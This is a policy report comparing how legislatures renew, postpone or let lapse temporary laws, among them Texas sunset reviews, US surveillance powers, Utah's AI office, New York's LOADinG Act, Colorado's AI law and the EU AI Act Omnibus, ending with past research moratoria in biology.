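Texas kept its sunset system. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, created in 1977, consists of ten legislators and two members of the public. A permanent professional staff studies each agency, usually about every 12 years, and publishes a report. After a public hearing, the commission recommends whether to keep the agency and what to change. By the commission's own count, over 500 reviews have led the state to abolish about 40 agencies and to merge or transfer about 50 more. It also says that the legislature has adopted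 about 80 percent of its recommendations since 2001. Most of the effect therefore comes from changing agencies that survive.

### Who loses when a law expires

One explanation for these different outcomes is that a law is likely to be renewed if its expiry would hurt an organised group or agency, and unlikely to be renewed if its benefits are spread thinly across many people. Congress's habit of renewing tax breaks fits this explanation, and the laws described above provide a wider test of it.

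| Law | Who would lose most by expiry | What happened | Does the explanation fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban | The public, with benefits spread thinly | Lapsed in 2004 | Yes |
| 14 Patriot Act powers | The FBI and Justice Department | Permanent from 2006 | Yes |
| Three other surveillance powers | The same agencies | Extended repeatedly, then lapsed in 2020 | Until 2020 |
| Internet Tax Freedom Act | Internet providers and their customers | Two lapses, then permanent from 2016 | Yes |
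| Voting preclearance | Minority voters, with organised representatives | Renewed four times | Yes |
| CISA 2015 | Companies that share threat data | Two lapses and short extensions | Partly |
| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies | Renewed in 2012, 2018 and 2024; lapsed in 2026 | Until 2026 |

This table compares cases chosen for their differences, so the number of successes does not measure how often the explanation works. The explanation also fits the weapons ban less well than the table suggests. The ban had organised supporters in the police organisations and gun control groups that campaigned for renewal. But the National Rifle Association, which was also organised, opposed them, and they would not lose money or powers if the ban expired. Renewal seems to depend on how much the organised supporters stand to lose, and whether anyone equally organised wants the law to end.

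The recent lapses happened despite strong support. Intelligence agencies had a major stake in Section 702, and the government says that over 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it. CISA 2015 had the support of the White House and a broad business coalition. In both cases, supporters got renewal onto the agenda but could not force a vote on their own terms.

Because organised beneficiaries wanted these laws renewed, other people could also use the renewal bills as leverage. Paul could demand a provision on speech because so many colleagues wanted the cybersecurity law. Texas politicians used the same tactic in 2017, when a routine bill to keep several agencies running, including the board that licenses doctors, got caught in a fight over property taxes and which bathrooms transgender people could use. The governor had to call a special session to keep the agencies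 open. In Israel's tied vote of 2021, right-wing opposition parties that favoured the restrictions voted against extending them in order to weaken a new government.

Arrangements that soften a lapse protect people from sudden disruption, but they also give legislators less reason to compromise by the deadline. Congress faced no sudden loss of intelligence in June 2026 because the court's approval still had about nine months to run. Companies kept sharing threat data when CISA 2015 expired, and one proposed bill would have restored their legal protection retroactively.

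Changes in party control don't explain these two cases any better. The weapons ban fits, since a Democratic Congress passed it and a Republican one let it expire. But Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, when the parties shared power, and let it lapse in 2026, when Republicans held both chambers and the presidency. Both laws split the parties internally, so party control was a poor guide to whether a majority would agree on terms. The Senate's usual 60-vote requirement also gave the minority party influence over the outcome.

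### How often renewal involved an evaluation

Nobody seems to have measured how often legislatures evaluate laws before renewing them, but the American security laws give a rough idea. Since December 2009, Congress has extended Section 702, CISA 2015 and the three surveillance powers about 16 times. Only three extensions, in 2015, 2018 and 2024, substantially changed what the government could do. The others mostly just moved the expiry date, many by only weeks or months. Counting only those three probably understates how often legislators examined the evidence, because some of the other extensions may have followed serious private review, and legislators can reasonably study a law and leave it unchanged.

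The deadlines did matter for the three substantial changes. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that Congress has generally made its amendments to Section 702 at renewal. In 2024 Congress made 56 changes, including yearly training for FBI staff who search the data and tighter oversight of searches about politicians, journalists and religious groups. But much of the information behind the reforms came from outside the renewal process. Snowden's leak revealed the bulk collection that Congress ended in 2015. Congress had already extended the business-records power four times since 2009 without a public debate about that programme.

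The 2024 changes did not settle the debate over the law either. The FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, but the 2024 act does not explain the whole fall, because it largely wrote into law approval procedures that the FBI already had. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026) found that, as the next deadline approached, supporters and critics disagreed about what the figures showed.

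Australia evaluated its temporary security powers thoroughly, but the evaluations changed little. In 2005 its parliament created control orders, which restrict a person's movements and contacts without a conviction, and preventative detention orders, which allow police to hold someone briefly without charge. Both had a ten-year sunset clause. In 2012 Bret Walker, the independent monitor of the country's security laws, recommended repealing them. A government-commissioned review the following year recommended abolishing preventative detention orders and keeping control orders with stronger safeguards. In 2014, amid alarm about Australians joining the war in Syria and Iraq, parliament extended both powers, and it has extended them again since.

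Nicola McGarrity, Rishi Gulati and George Williams argued in a 2012 study of Australian anti-terror laws that sunset clauses rarely led Parliament to seriously reconsider the laws. Parliament had attached them to only a few of the dozens of anti-terror laws it passed after 2001. The agencies that held the powers wanted to keep them, and few legislators wanted to be responsible for removing a power if an attack followed.

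Bar-Siman-Tov and Harari-Heit list common failures in Israel's use of temporary laws, including the lack of any mechanism for evaluation, repeated extensions and uninformed decisions about whether to extend. If a parliament collects no evidence while a law is in force, it has little to examine when the law is due to expire.

*New Directions for Israel's Regulation Policy* (Klein, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion, though it is much more favourable to deregulation. Klein finds that when governments lack the means to review expiring regulations, they usually re-enact them as they are, because many fields cannot do without rules. A sunset clause prompts a real reassessment only if politicians are willing to spend time and political capital on it and an expert body can do the research. Texas has permanent staff for this research. Klein proposes that such a body in Israel study a selection of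 expiring regulations in depth, and assumes that the government will renew the rest unchanged.

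## AI laws written with an end date

Few AI laws have a sunset clause, and fewer have reached their end date. Utah's law comes closest to an experiment, because the state created an office to collect evidence.

### Utah's AI office

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024) took effect on 1 May 2024. The law required businesses to tell consumers who asked that they were dealing with generative AI, and required members of licensed occupations to disclose this without being asked. It also created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy to run a "learning laboratory", in which companies can test AI products under agreements that relax some state rules. An agreement could last 12 months and be extended once for another 12.

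The chapter that set up the office and its laboratory was due to expire on 1 May 2025, while the disclosure duty was in another part of the code and was permanent. The act contains no reason for the date. One year was too short for a serious trial, because a company that signed a 12-month agreement on the first day would have finished its test on the day the office closed.

In March 2025 Utah adopted the two-page *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025), whose only substantive change was to move the end date to 1 July 2027. The Utah Legislature's longer *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025) made the same change but also narrowed the disclosure duty. A consumer now has to make a "clear and unambiguous request" to learn whether AI is involved. Licensed professionals have to volunteer the information only in "high-risk" interactions, such as those that collect health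 data or provide legal advice.

Legislators thus weakened the duty after a year, even though it had no end date, and left the temporary office as it was. The change may not have hurt consumers much, however, because the new law also shields a business from enforcement if its AI identifies itself at the start of every conversation and throughout. A business that wants this protection must tell even people who never ask.

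The office chose mental health as its first subject, and its work contributed to a law on mental health chatbots that Utah adopted in the same month as the extension. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026) then required the office to audit companies' tests regularly and allowed two extensions of each agreement instead of one.

The 2026 amendments did not change the July 2027 end date, but a company that signed an agreement in the summer of 2026 could apply for extensions into 2029, two years after the office is due to close. This suggests that legislators expect to renew the office. Utah's last regular session before the deadline runs from January to March 2027. In *Utah is studying AI in the wild today to help lawmakers write*, Banta (2026) reported in September that companies were still testing products while officials studied what rules the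 state might need. If the office lapses, the disclosure duty will remain but companies will lose their route to relaxed rules, so they have a reason to ask for renewal.

### New York's limits on replacing state workers

New York put an end date on a restriction on government use of AI. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law, known as the LOADinG Act, in December 2024. It required agencies to assess automated systems before using them and to keep humans meaningfully involved in certain decisions. It also barred agencies from using them to displace employees or take over their existing duties.

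The legislature passed the bill without an end date. Bloomberg Government's *NY Worker AI Protections to Sunset in 2028 Under Hochul Changes* (2024) reported that Governor Hochul struck a last-minute deal before signing it. Under the deal, the worker protections would expire in July 2028, and agencies would not have to test whether a system might undermine civil liberties. New York governors often sign a bill after the legislature agrees to amend it soon afterward. These amendments are negotiated in private, so the public record doesn't show why the two sides chose 2028.

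The legislature made the agreed changes in February 2025. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended* describes how the amendment removed the rules on human review and impact assessments but kept the worker protections. The same thing then happened again, and Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history of the law, traces its main duties through four enactments.

| Duty | December 2024 | February 2025 | December 2025 | February 2026 |
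|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | Required from December 2025 | Repealed | Restored and extended to local agencies | Repealed |
| Human review | Required from December 2025 | Repealed | Partly restored | Repealed |
| Ban on replacing workers | State agencies; no end date | State agencies; ends July 2028 | Extended to school districts and public universities | Extended to local government; ends July 2028 |

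The impact assessments were the part of the law most like an AI safety duty, and the legislature repealed them twice before they applied to any agency. The worker protections spread to most public employers in the state. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026), the latest amendment, put the expanded protections under the same July 2028 deadline.

The worker protections benefited organised groups. Two education unions helped to draft the expansion, and in January 2026 CSEA, a large public employees' union, announced the result to its members in *Legislative Victory* (2026). No comparable group stood to lose money or jobs if agencies stopped assessing their systems. The end date may also have helped by making the protections acceptable to Governor Hochul, but nobody outside the negotiations knows whether she would have accepted impact assessments on the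 same terms.

The sunset clause does not require anyone to evaluate the protections before they expire, and there may be little evidence to evaluate. The Manhattan Institute found no formal disputes under the law, though such cases often stay confidential for a year or more. The institute argues that the ban will deter agencies from useful automation because the law leaves key terms such as "displacement" undefined. The timing of the deadline favors the unions, since every seat in the legislature is up for election four months later.

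### California's ban on facial recognition in body cameras

California has let an AI restriction lapse. The California Legislature's *Law enforcement* (2019), or AB 1215, barred police from using facial recognition and other biometric surveillance on body cameras or their footage. Anyone could ask a court to stop a violation. The ban lasted from January 2020 until 1 January 2023. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Police body cams should not be tools of surveillance* (2022), an editorial that favoured the ban, attributes the time limit entirely to pressure from police agencies.

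The ban seems to have affected police practice before it took effect. In December 2019, San Diego announced that it would shut down one of the largest facial recognition programmes, according to the Tenth Amendment Center (2023), which campaigns against such surveillance.

In 2022 State Senator Steven Bradford proposed making the ban permanent. FastDemocracy's *Law enforcement* (2022) records a Senate vote of 19 to 9 in favour on 26 May. The bill still failed because it needed 21 votes, a majority of all 40 senators, and 12 did not vote. The Senate agreed to reconsider the bill but shelved it the next day. Senators who did not want to oppose the ban openly could help to end it by not voting. If the ban had already been permanent, its opponents would have needed 21 Senate votes to repeal it, and only nine senators voted against the bill.

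In 2023, Assembly Member Lori Wilson tried to revive the ban with a bill that originally set a ten-year term. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cut the term to three years because the technology can improve quickly, according to its analysis of the bill, *Law enforcement* (2023). More than 50 civil rights and social justice organisations supported the bill, and more than 20 law enforcement organisations opposed it.

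None of the committee's evidence came from the ban, because AB 1215 had not required a study and a complete ban produces no data on how well the banned technology would have worked. The committee's analysis relied on outside research, including a 2020 Purdue University dissertation that found error rates as high as 100 percent when the person wearing the camera was moving. Almost all of this evidence favoured renewal.

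According to LegiScan's *Law enforcement* (2023), the revival bill passed the Assembly by 41 votes to 17, the minimum it needed in the 80-seat chamber. It cleared a Senate committee, but in September 2023 Senator Steve Glazer had it moved to the inactive file. The following August, legislators replaced the entire text with a labour law exemption for the construction industry, as the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB1034* (2024) shows.

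A milder bill to regulate police facial recognition, AB 1814, also died in 2024, this time with civil rights groups among its opponents. The ACLU of Northern California led a coalition of more than 70 organisations, which argued that the bill would condone face surveillance and would not have prevented any known wrongful arrest. Once a ban has lapsed, its supporters risk having no statewide rule if they reject a weaker bill, a risk they don't face while the ban is in force.

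### Bans that legislators reversed

Some facial recognition bans without an end date have also been short-lived. In July 2021, Virginia began barring local police from using the technology without the legislature's permission. The legislature gave that permission in 2022, and the ban ended that July, after one year. Police could then use systems that had scored at least 98 percent accuracy in federal tests, for a list of approved purposes.

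New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020. In July 2022, after a rise in violent crime, the city council voted 4 to 2 to let police use it to investigate serious offences, with a supervisor's approval and reports to the council. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the city's police had been receiving live alerts from a private network of facial recognition cameras, apparently in breach of the new limits.

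The Virginia and New Orleans bans ended sooner than California's, so a permanent ban does not always outlast a temporary one. But these two are examples of reversal, and other bans have lasted much longer, including San Francisco's from 2019. Virginia and New Orleans also had to vote publicly to change their bans, and both replaced them with conditions on police use, while California's expired with nothing to replace it.

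### France's Olympic surveillance trial

A French law of May 2023 on the Paris Olympics gave police and transport operators temporary permission to use software to analyse video from cameras at large sporting, recreational and cultural events. They could use it to look for eight kinds of incident, including abandoned bags, fires, dangerous crowding and people entering closed areas. The law prohibited facial recognition. The trial could continue until 31 March 2025, well after the Games, and the government had to have it evaluated.

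An independent committee chaired by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied greatly with the task and the location. The software was fairly good at detecting people who entered closed areas or moved in the wrong direction, less reliable at measuring crowds, and poor at spotting abandoned objects. At the national rail company, it produced 270 alerts for abandoned objects. About 62 percent were false alarms, and staff considered only 21 useful.

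Officials had begun to argue for an extension before seeing these results. In September 2024 Laurent Nuñez, then the Paris police chief, told members of parliament that the trial had been a success and should continue. Parliament voted in March 2025 to extend it to 2027 in a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April because it had too little connection with the original bill, and by then the trial had expired. The government tried again with a law on the 2030 Winter Olympics, which revived the trial in 2026 and set a new end date of 31 December 2027.

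The lapse worked as a safeguard in one respect, because a procedural mistake ended the power instead of leaving it in place. The evaluation had less effect, because supporters could argue that mixed results called for more testing. That argument is reasonable for software that is still improving, but it would justify another extension after any result short of complete success.

### Temporary bans on regulating AI

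In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI. Frazier and Thierer, who supported the moratorium, explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (2025) that states could still have enforced laws that make it easier to deploy AI, and general laws that treat AI the same way as comparable technology. For example, states could still have enforced a general ban on deceptive advertising, but probably not a law requiring AI developers alone to test their models.

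A moratorium of this kind gives developers temporary permission. It would have suspended enforcement of the state laws without repealing them, so they could have applied again when it ended, unless Congress extended it. Frazier and Thierer cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent for leaving a new industry room to grow. Congress eventually made that act permanent, so critics could cite it as a reason to doubt that an AI moratorium would be temporary.

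Supporters put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, not the usual 60 votes. Under the Senate's Byrd rule, these bills can't include provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senators tried to satisfy the rule by linking the moratorium to federal broadband funding. Frazier and Thierer note that the rule was itself meant to be temporary, but Congress made it permanent in 1990.

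At the end of June, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a leading Republican critic, agreed with Senator Ted Cruz to cut the term to five years. The compromise also exempted state laws on subjects such as child online safety, as long as they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics feared that this condition would cancel the exemptions. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* dismissed the concern and predicted that states would instead disguise AI rules as general laws.

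Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis opposed. The House did not try to restore it, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), and President Trump signed the bill without it on 4 July. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost. Still, halving the term did not save the proposal. The main dispute was over which state laws it would suspend while Congress had no federal rules to replace them.

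States continued to legislate, and in September 2025 California adopted SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. That month Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced a bill to impose a five-year moratorium on state AI laws. In the autumn, Republican leaders tried to use the annual defence bill to override state AI laws, but dropped the provision in December for lack of support.

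Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws that the administration considers onerous, and he criticised Colorado's AI law, which the state had already postponed. He told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, and the White House sent Congress its recommendations in March 2026.

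Neither the order nor the proposed override of state laws has an end date. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, but the threat of lawsuits and lost funding can discourage states from passing or enforcing one. A later president could revoke the order, whereas the moratorium would have ended automatically.

### End dates in federal AI bills

Some federal proposals for AI rules contain time limits. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy before releasing them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within about a year of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

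Cruz's SANDBOX Act, from the same month, would let AI companies apply for two-year waivers from federal rules. A company could renew a waiver up to four times, for a total of ten years. Under both bills, inaction by Congress would favor developers. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's requirement that developers submit their models for testing would end after seven years if Congress did nothing. Under Cruz's bill, a company could keep its exemption for the full ten years without Congress voting on it again, as long as federal officials kept approving the renewals.

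## AI laws postponed before they take effect

In 2025 and 2026, Colorado and the European Union both postponed major AI rules before anyone had to comply with them, and Colorado then replaced its law with a narrower one. This happened even though a law with a future start date takes effect unless its opponents change it, which seems to put its supporters in a stronger position than if they had to persuade the legislature to renew a law with a sunset clause.

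### How a delay becomes a revision

Legislators usually set a start date a year or more ahead so that companies can prepare and officials can write detailed guidance. The law may, for example, require a company to manage the risks of its hiring software without explaining which tests would be enough. If the guidance is late, companies tell legislators that they can't comply in time. Legislators who disagree about what the law should contain may still agree on a new date. Supporters can accept a short delay because it leaves the law in place, while opponents get several more months to try to change what it requires.

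Before an AI law takes effect, nobody has used it to challenge an unfair decision and there is no evidence of whether it works, but companies can already estimate what it will cost them. Fewer companies have paid to comply at that stage than after the start date, so fewer have a reason to defend the law.

Companies that expect a delay can also help cause it. Suppose preparing now costs a company 100. Waiting will cost it 130 for a rushed effort if the date holds, but only 60 if legislators postpone and simplify the law. If the date has a probability p of holding, waiting costs 130p + 60(1 − p) on average, which is less than 100 when p is below about 57%. A company that puts the probability below that can expect to save money by waiting. If many companies wait, they can truthfully tell legislators that their industry isn't ready. A postponement also gives companies reason to doubt the next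 date.

### Colorado's AI Act

In May 2024 Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205, the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, which was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It covered "high-risk" systems used in important decisions about people, such as whether to offer them a job, a home or a loan. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment that results from using the system. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* lists the other main duties, including annual impact assessments, risk management programmes and notifying the attorney general of discrimination.

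Polis had reservations about the law and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that legislators could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session. In a special session that August, several competing bills failed, and legislators postponed the law's effective date instead.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) postponed the state's AI law from February 1, 2026 to June 30, 2026. The act changed only the date, although its title includes the words "to increase transparency for algorithmic systems". It passed the House on August 26 and Governor Polis signed it two days later, according to Plural Policy's *Increase Transparency for Algorithmic Systems* (2025).

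The law's opponents used the extra five months to work against it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a working group that Polis had set up in October 2025 proposed a replacement in mid-March, which the legislature later adopted almost word for word. In April Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026) reports that a magistrate judge blocked the state from enforcing the law on 27 April.

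If legislators had kept the original date, the law would have been in effect for more than two months when the judge blocked it. It might not have survived anyway, since xAI could have sued earlier and Polis had wanted changes from the start. But opponents would have had to remove duties that some companies were already carrying out.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old law was due to take effect. Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored the 2024 law, its postponement and its replacement.

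### What Colorado removed and what it kept

The 2025 act kept every duty and only delayed the start date. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) delayed it by another six months, to 1 January 2027, and also removed the law's main preventive duties. These would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess the impact of their systems, run risk management programmes and notify the attorney general of discrimination.

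The replacement law kept a version of the old law's rights for individuals. A company must tell people that it uses automated technology in important decisions about them. If the result is unfavourable, it has 30 days to explain the technology's role. People can then ask the company to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision. The 2024 law required human review on appeal where "technically feasible", while the new one requires it only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which makes it easier for companies to refuse because of cost.

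Some changes made the law broader. Loring and Ramsden noted in *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* (2026) that the draft covered many screening and scoring tools that companies had assumed were outside the old law. The final act also voids contract terms that would let developers or users of such tools pass on liability for their own unlawful discrimination.

Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but they mostly help people after they have been harmed, and someone who loses a job offer may never learn that software treated them unfairly. The old law would have required companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained.

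Senate President James Coleman, a sponsor of the replacement for Colorado's 2024 AI law, said that it protects consumers and is "reasonable for businesses to comply with" (Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*). Technology companies had warned that the 2024 law would lead firms to avoid Colorado, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The privacy group EPIC, in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), emphasised that legislators had repealed significant parts of the law and delayed it again.

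### Colorado's next deadline

The new law has the same timing problem as the old one. The attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to write rules on what companies must disclose and how they must handle requests for human review, but companies' duties begin that day. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming it would need the equivalent of 0.4 full-time staff.

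The department published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. In response, business groups asked for more time. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, proposed that the duties start at least a year after the department finishes the rules. Consumer groups including EPIC asked for stronger rules.

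The department kept the January date but said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. As Crenshaw points out, this assurance doesn't bind the department, so companies can't rely on it. It also weakens the law's protection of consumers, because a company may at first face no consequences for an ordinary mistake. Officials can thus delay part of a law's effect without asking the legislature to change the date.

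Under the act, the attorney general must also usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing, if correction is possible. This requirement lasts until 2030 and expires automatically, so enforcement will become stricter if the legislature does nothing.

On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the law to start on time. The xAI lawsuit could still delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

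### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties were to apply in stages, the last in August 2027. Its most demanding rules cover high-risk systems. Before selling one, a company has to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it works and make human oversight possible. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to systems for sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring and education, and a year later to AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and lifts.

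The Act describes these duties in general terms. European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into detailed technical specifications, called harmonised standards. A company that follows these standards is legally presumed to comply with the rules they cover. The European Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the bodies missed that deadline. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules.

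In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the European Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but on 19 November it put forward its own delay in the *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules would apply six or twelve months after the Commission decided that standards and other support were available. Even without that support, the rules would apply to sensitive uses by 2 December 2027 and to AI in products by 2 August 2028.

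The European Parliament and the member states removed the condition and fixed those two dates. Companies therefore got the longest delay the Commission had proposed, even if the standards are ready sooner. They also know when the rules will apply, and the Commission can't decide the date. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), urges the Commission to have the supporting material ready in good time, but the rules will apply on the new dates even if it doesn't. If the standards are late again, companies can repeat the argument they made in 2025.

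Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May 2026, and Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). Szczepanski (2026) found in *AI Omnibus* that many French liberals and socialists abstained. The member states adopted the text on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*), by which time companies that had prepared for August had done most of the work.

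### What the Omnibus delayed, weakened and added

The Omnibus changed the Act's content as well as its dates.

| Duty | Original start | New start | Change in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems for sensitive uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Core duties kept; simpler paperwork for smaller companies |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Narrower definition of a safety component; machinery moved to separate rules |
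| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for existing ones | None |
| AI training for staff | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged | Weakened |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 | New |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | Main duties kept |

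For sensitive uses, the change comes closest to a pure delay, but it will still have a lasting effect. The Act exempts systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus makes clear that selling one unit of a model by then is enough for a company to keep selling the same design. A hiring system that first goes on sale in November 2027 can therefore stay on the market without meeting the rules, whereas under the original timetable it would have had to comply from the start. AI products change often, so many may lose the exemption, but companies will have a reason to avoid significant redesigns. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

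The new definition of a safety component makes it clearer that software used only for convenience or efficiency is not high-risk, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone. This seems reasonable. AI in machinery moves out of the Act's main regime, but the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028. The Commission has yet to write those rules, and they will determine whether the change reduces protection.

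The training duty was more clearly reduced. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had a sufficient understanding of it. They now have to take measures that support staff in developing that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission's proposal would have gone further by moving the responsibility from companies to governments and the Commission, according to Loring and Ramsden. The duty had applied for almost 18 months before legislators weakened it, so a rule can still be revised after it takes effect.

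Legislators also used the Omnibus to add protections. The ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent followed a scandal over xAI's chatbot Grok. Legislators also added a rule for when a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one. The original developer must give that company technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless the developer had clearly ruled out such a use. Developers that fail to help can now be fined.

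### Whether the delays were justified

The best argument for the EU's delay is that some companies could not have complied on time. A few kinds of high-risk system need approval from an outside assessment body, and a company can't get that approval until its government has authorised a body to give it. For most other systems the standards are optional, so a company could have complied without them. But it would have had to guess how regulators in 27 countries would interpret general requirements, and might have had to redo the work when the standards arrived. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives this as one reason for the postponement.

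A delay rewards everyone who was slow, including the governments and standards bodies that missed their own deadlines. Industry experts also sit on the committees that write the standards, so they influence how soon the rules become workable, even though some of their employers benefit from delay.

Companies that prepared on time pay for work that their competitors can put off or avoid. In Colorado, some of that work is no longer needed. Tech Jack Solutions' *Colorado Replaced Its AI Law* (2026) describes compliance programmes built for the 2024 law as now "over-engineered". The loss is smaller for a company that based its programme on general guidance such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Loring and Ramsden recommend the framework because it remains useful when a particular law changes.

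Legislators could reduce this unfairness by postponing only the duties that depend on missing guidance. A company doesn't need a finished European standard to keep records of how its system behaves or to name a person responsible for its risks. Crenshaw suggested staggering Colorado's dates as a fallback, with the most important duties, such as human review, taking effect first. Colorado instead postponed every duty in 2025, and the EU postponed all the main requirements for high-risk systems together.

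### Why the duties for general-purpose models kept their date

The companies that asked for a pause in July 2025 wanted it to cover general-purpose models as well, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many different tasks. Developers of these models must document how they trained each one and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus did not change that date. The Commission's power to enforce them also took effect on schedule in August 2026, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026).

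The Omnibus doesn't explain why it left the duties for general-purpose models on schedule, but they avoided both problems it cites for the high-risk delay. The Commission alone supervises these models, so enforcement didn't have to wait for national authorities. In July 2025, the Commission had also published a code of practice that developers could use to show compliance before any harmonised standards existed.

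Timing probably helped too, because the duties had already applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Postponing them would have meant suspending rules that developers were supposed to be following. But legislators weakened the training duty even though it had applied for longer, which suggests that having a regulator and usable guidance in place mattered more.

The EU had also phased in its rules for developers of general-purpose models. The Commission could not fine them for the first year, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties for new models were already in force while developers adjusted, whereas companies with high-risk systems had no duties while they waited.

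## Pauses on research, testing and sales, and how they ended

Companies could carry on as before when Colorado and the EU postponed their AI rules, whereas a moratorium stops an activity while people work out the rules. Past moratoria turned out very differently depending on who had to stop, whether anyone could check that they had, what ended the pause and what replaced it.

### Three pauses in biology

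In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, made by joining genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying new genes for toxins, antibiotic resistance or tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory. The request had no legal force and nobody inspected laboratories. Scientists almost everywhere seem to have respected it, probably because only a few groups could do the work and most of them knew one another. Several signatories were giving up experiments of their own.

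The signatories also proposed an international meeting to decide what to do next. About 140 scientists attended it in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. In 1977 a team in San Francisco broke the guidelines by using a piece of DNA that NIH had not yet certified, which a journalist made public months later. NIH loosened the guidelines from 1978 as evidence grew that the risks were smaller than scientists had feared.

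In January 2012, after two teams had made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, about 40 flu researchers, including the leaders of both teams, announced a 60-day pause on such work. Governments had not settled their rules when the 60 days ran out, so the researchers extended the pause. They ended it in January 2013, judging that some countries had met its aims and others soon would. Researchers in the United States, or with US funding, could not resume the work until the US government finished setting its conditions for funding it.

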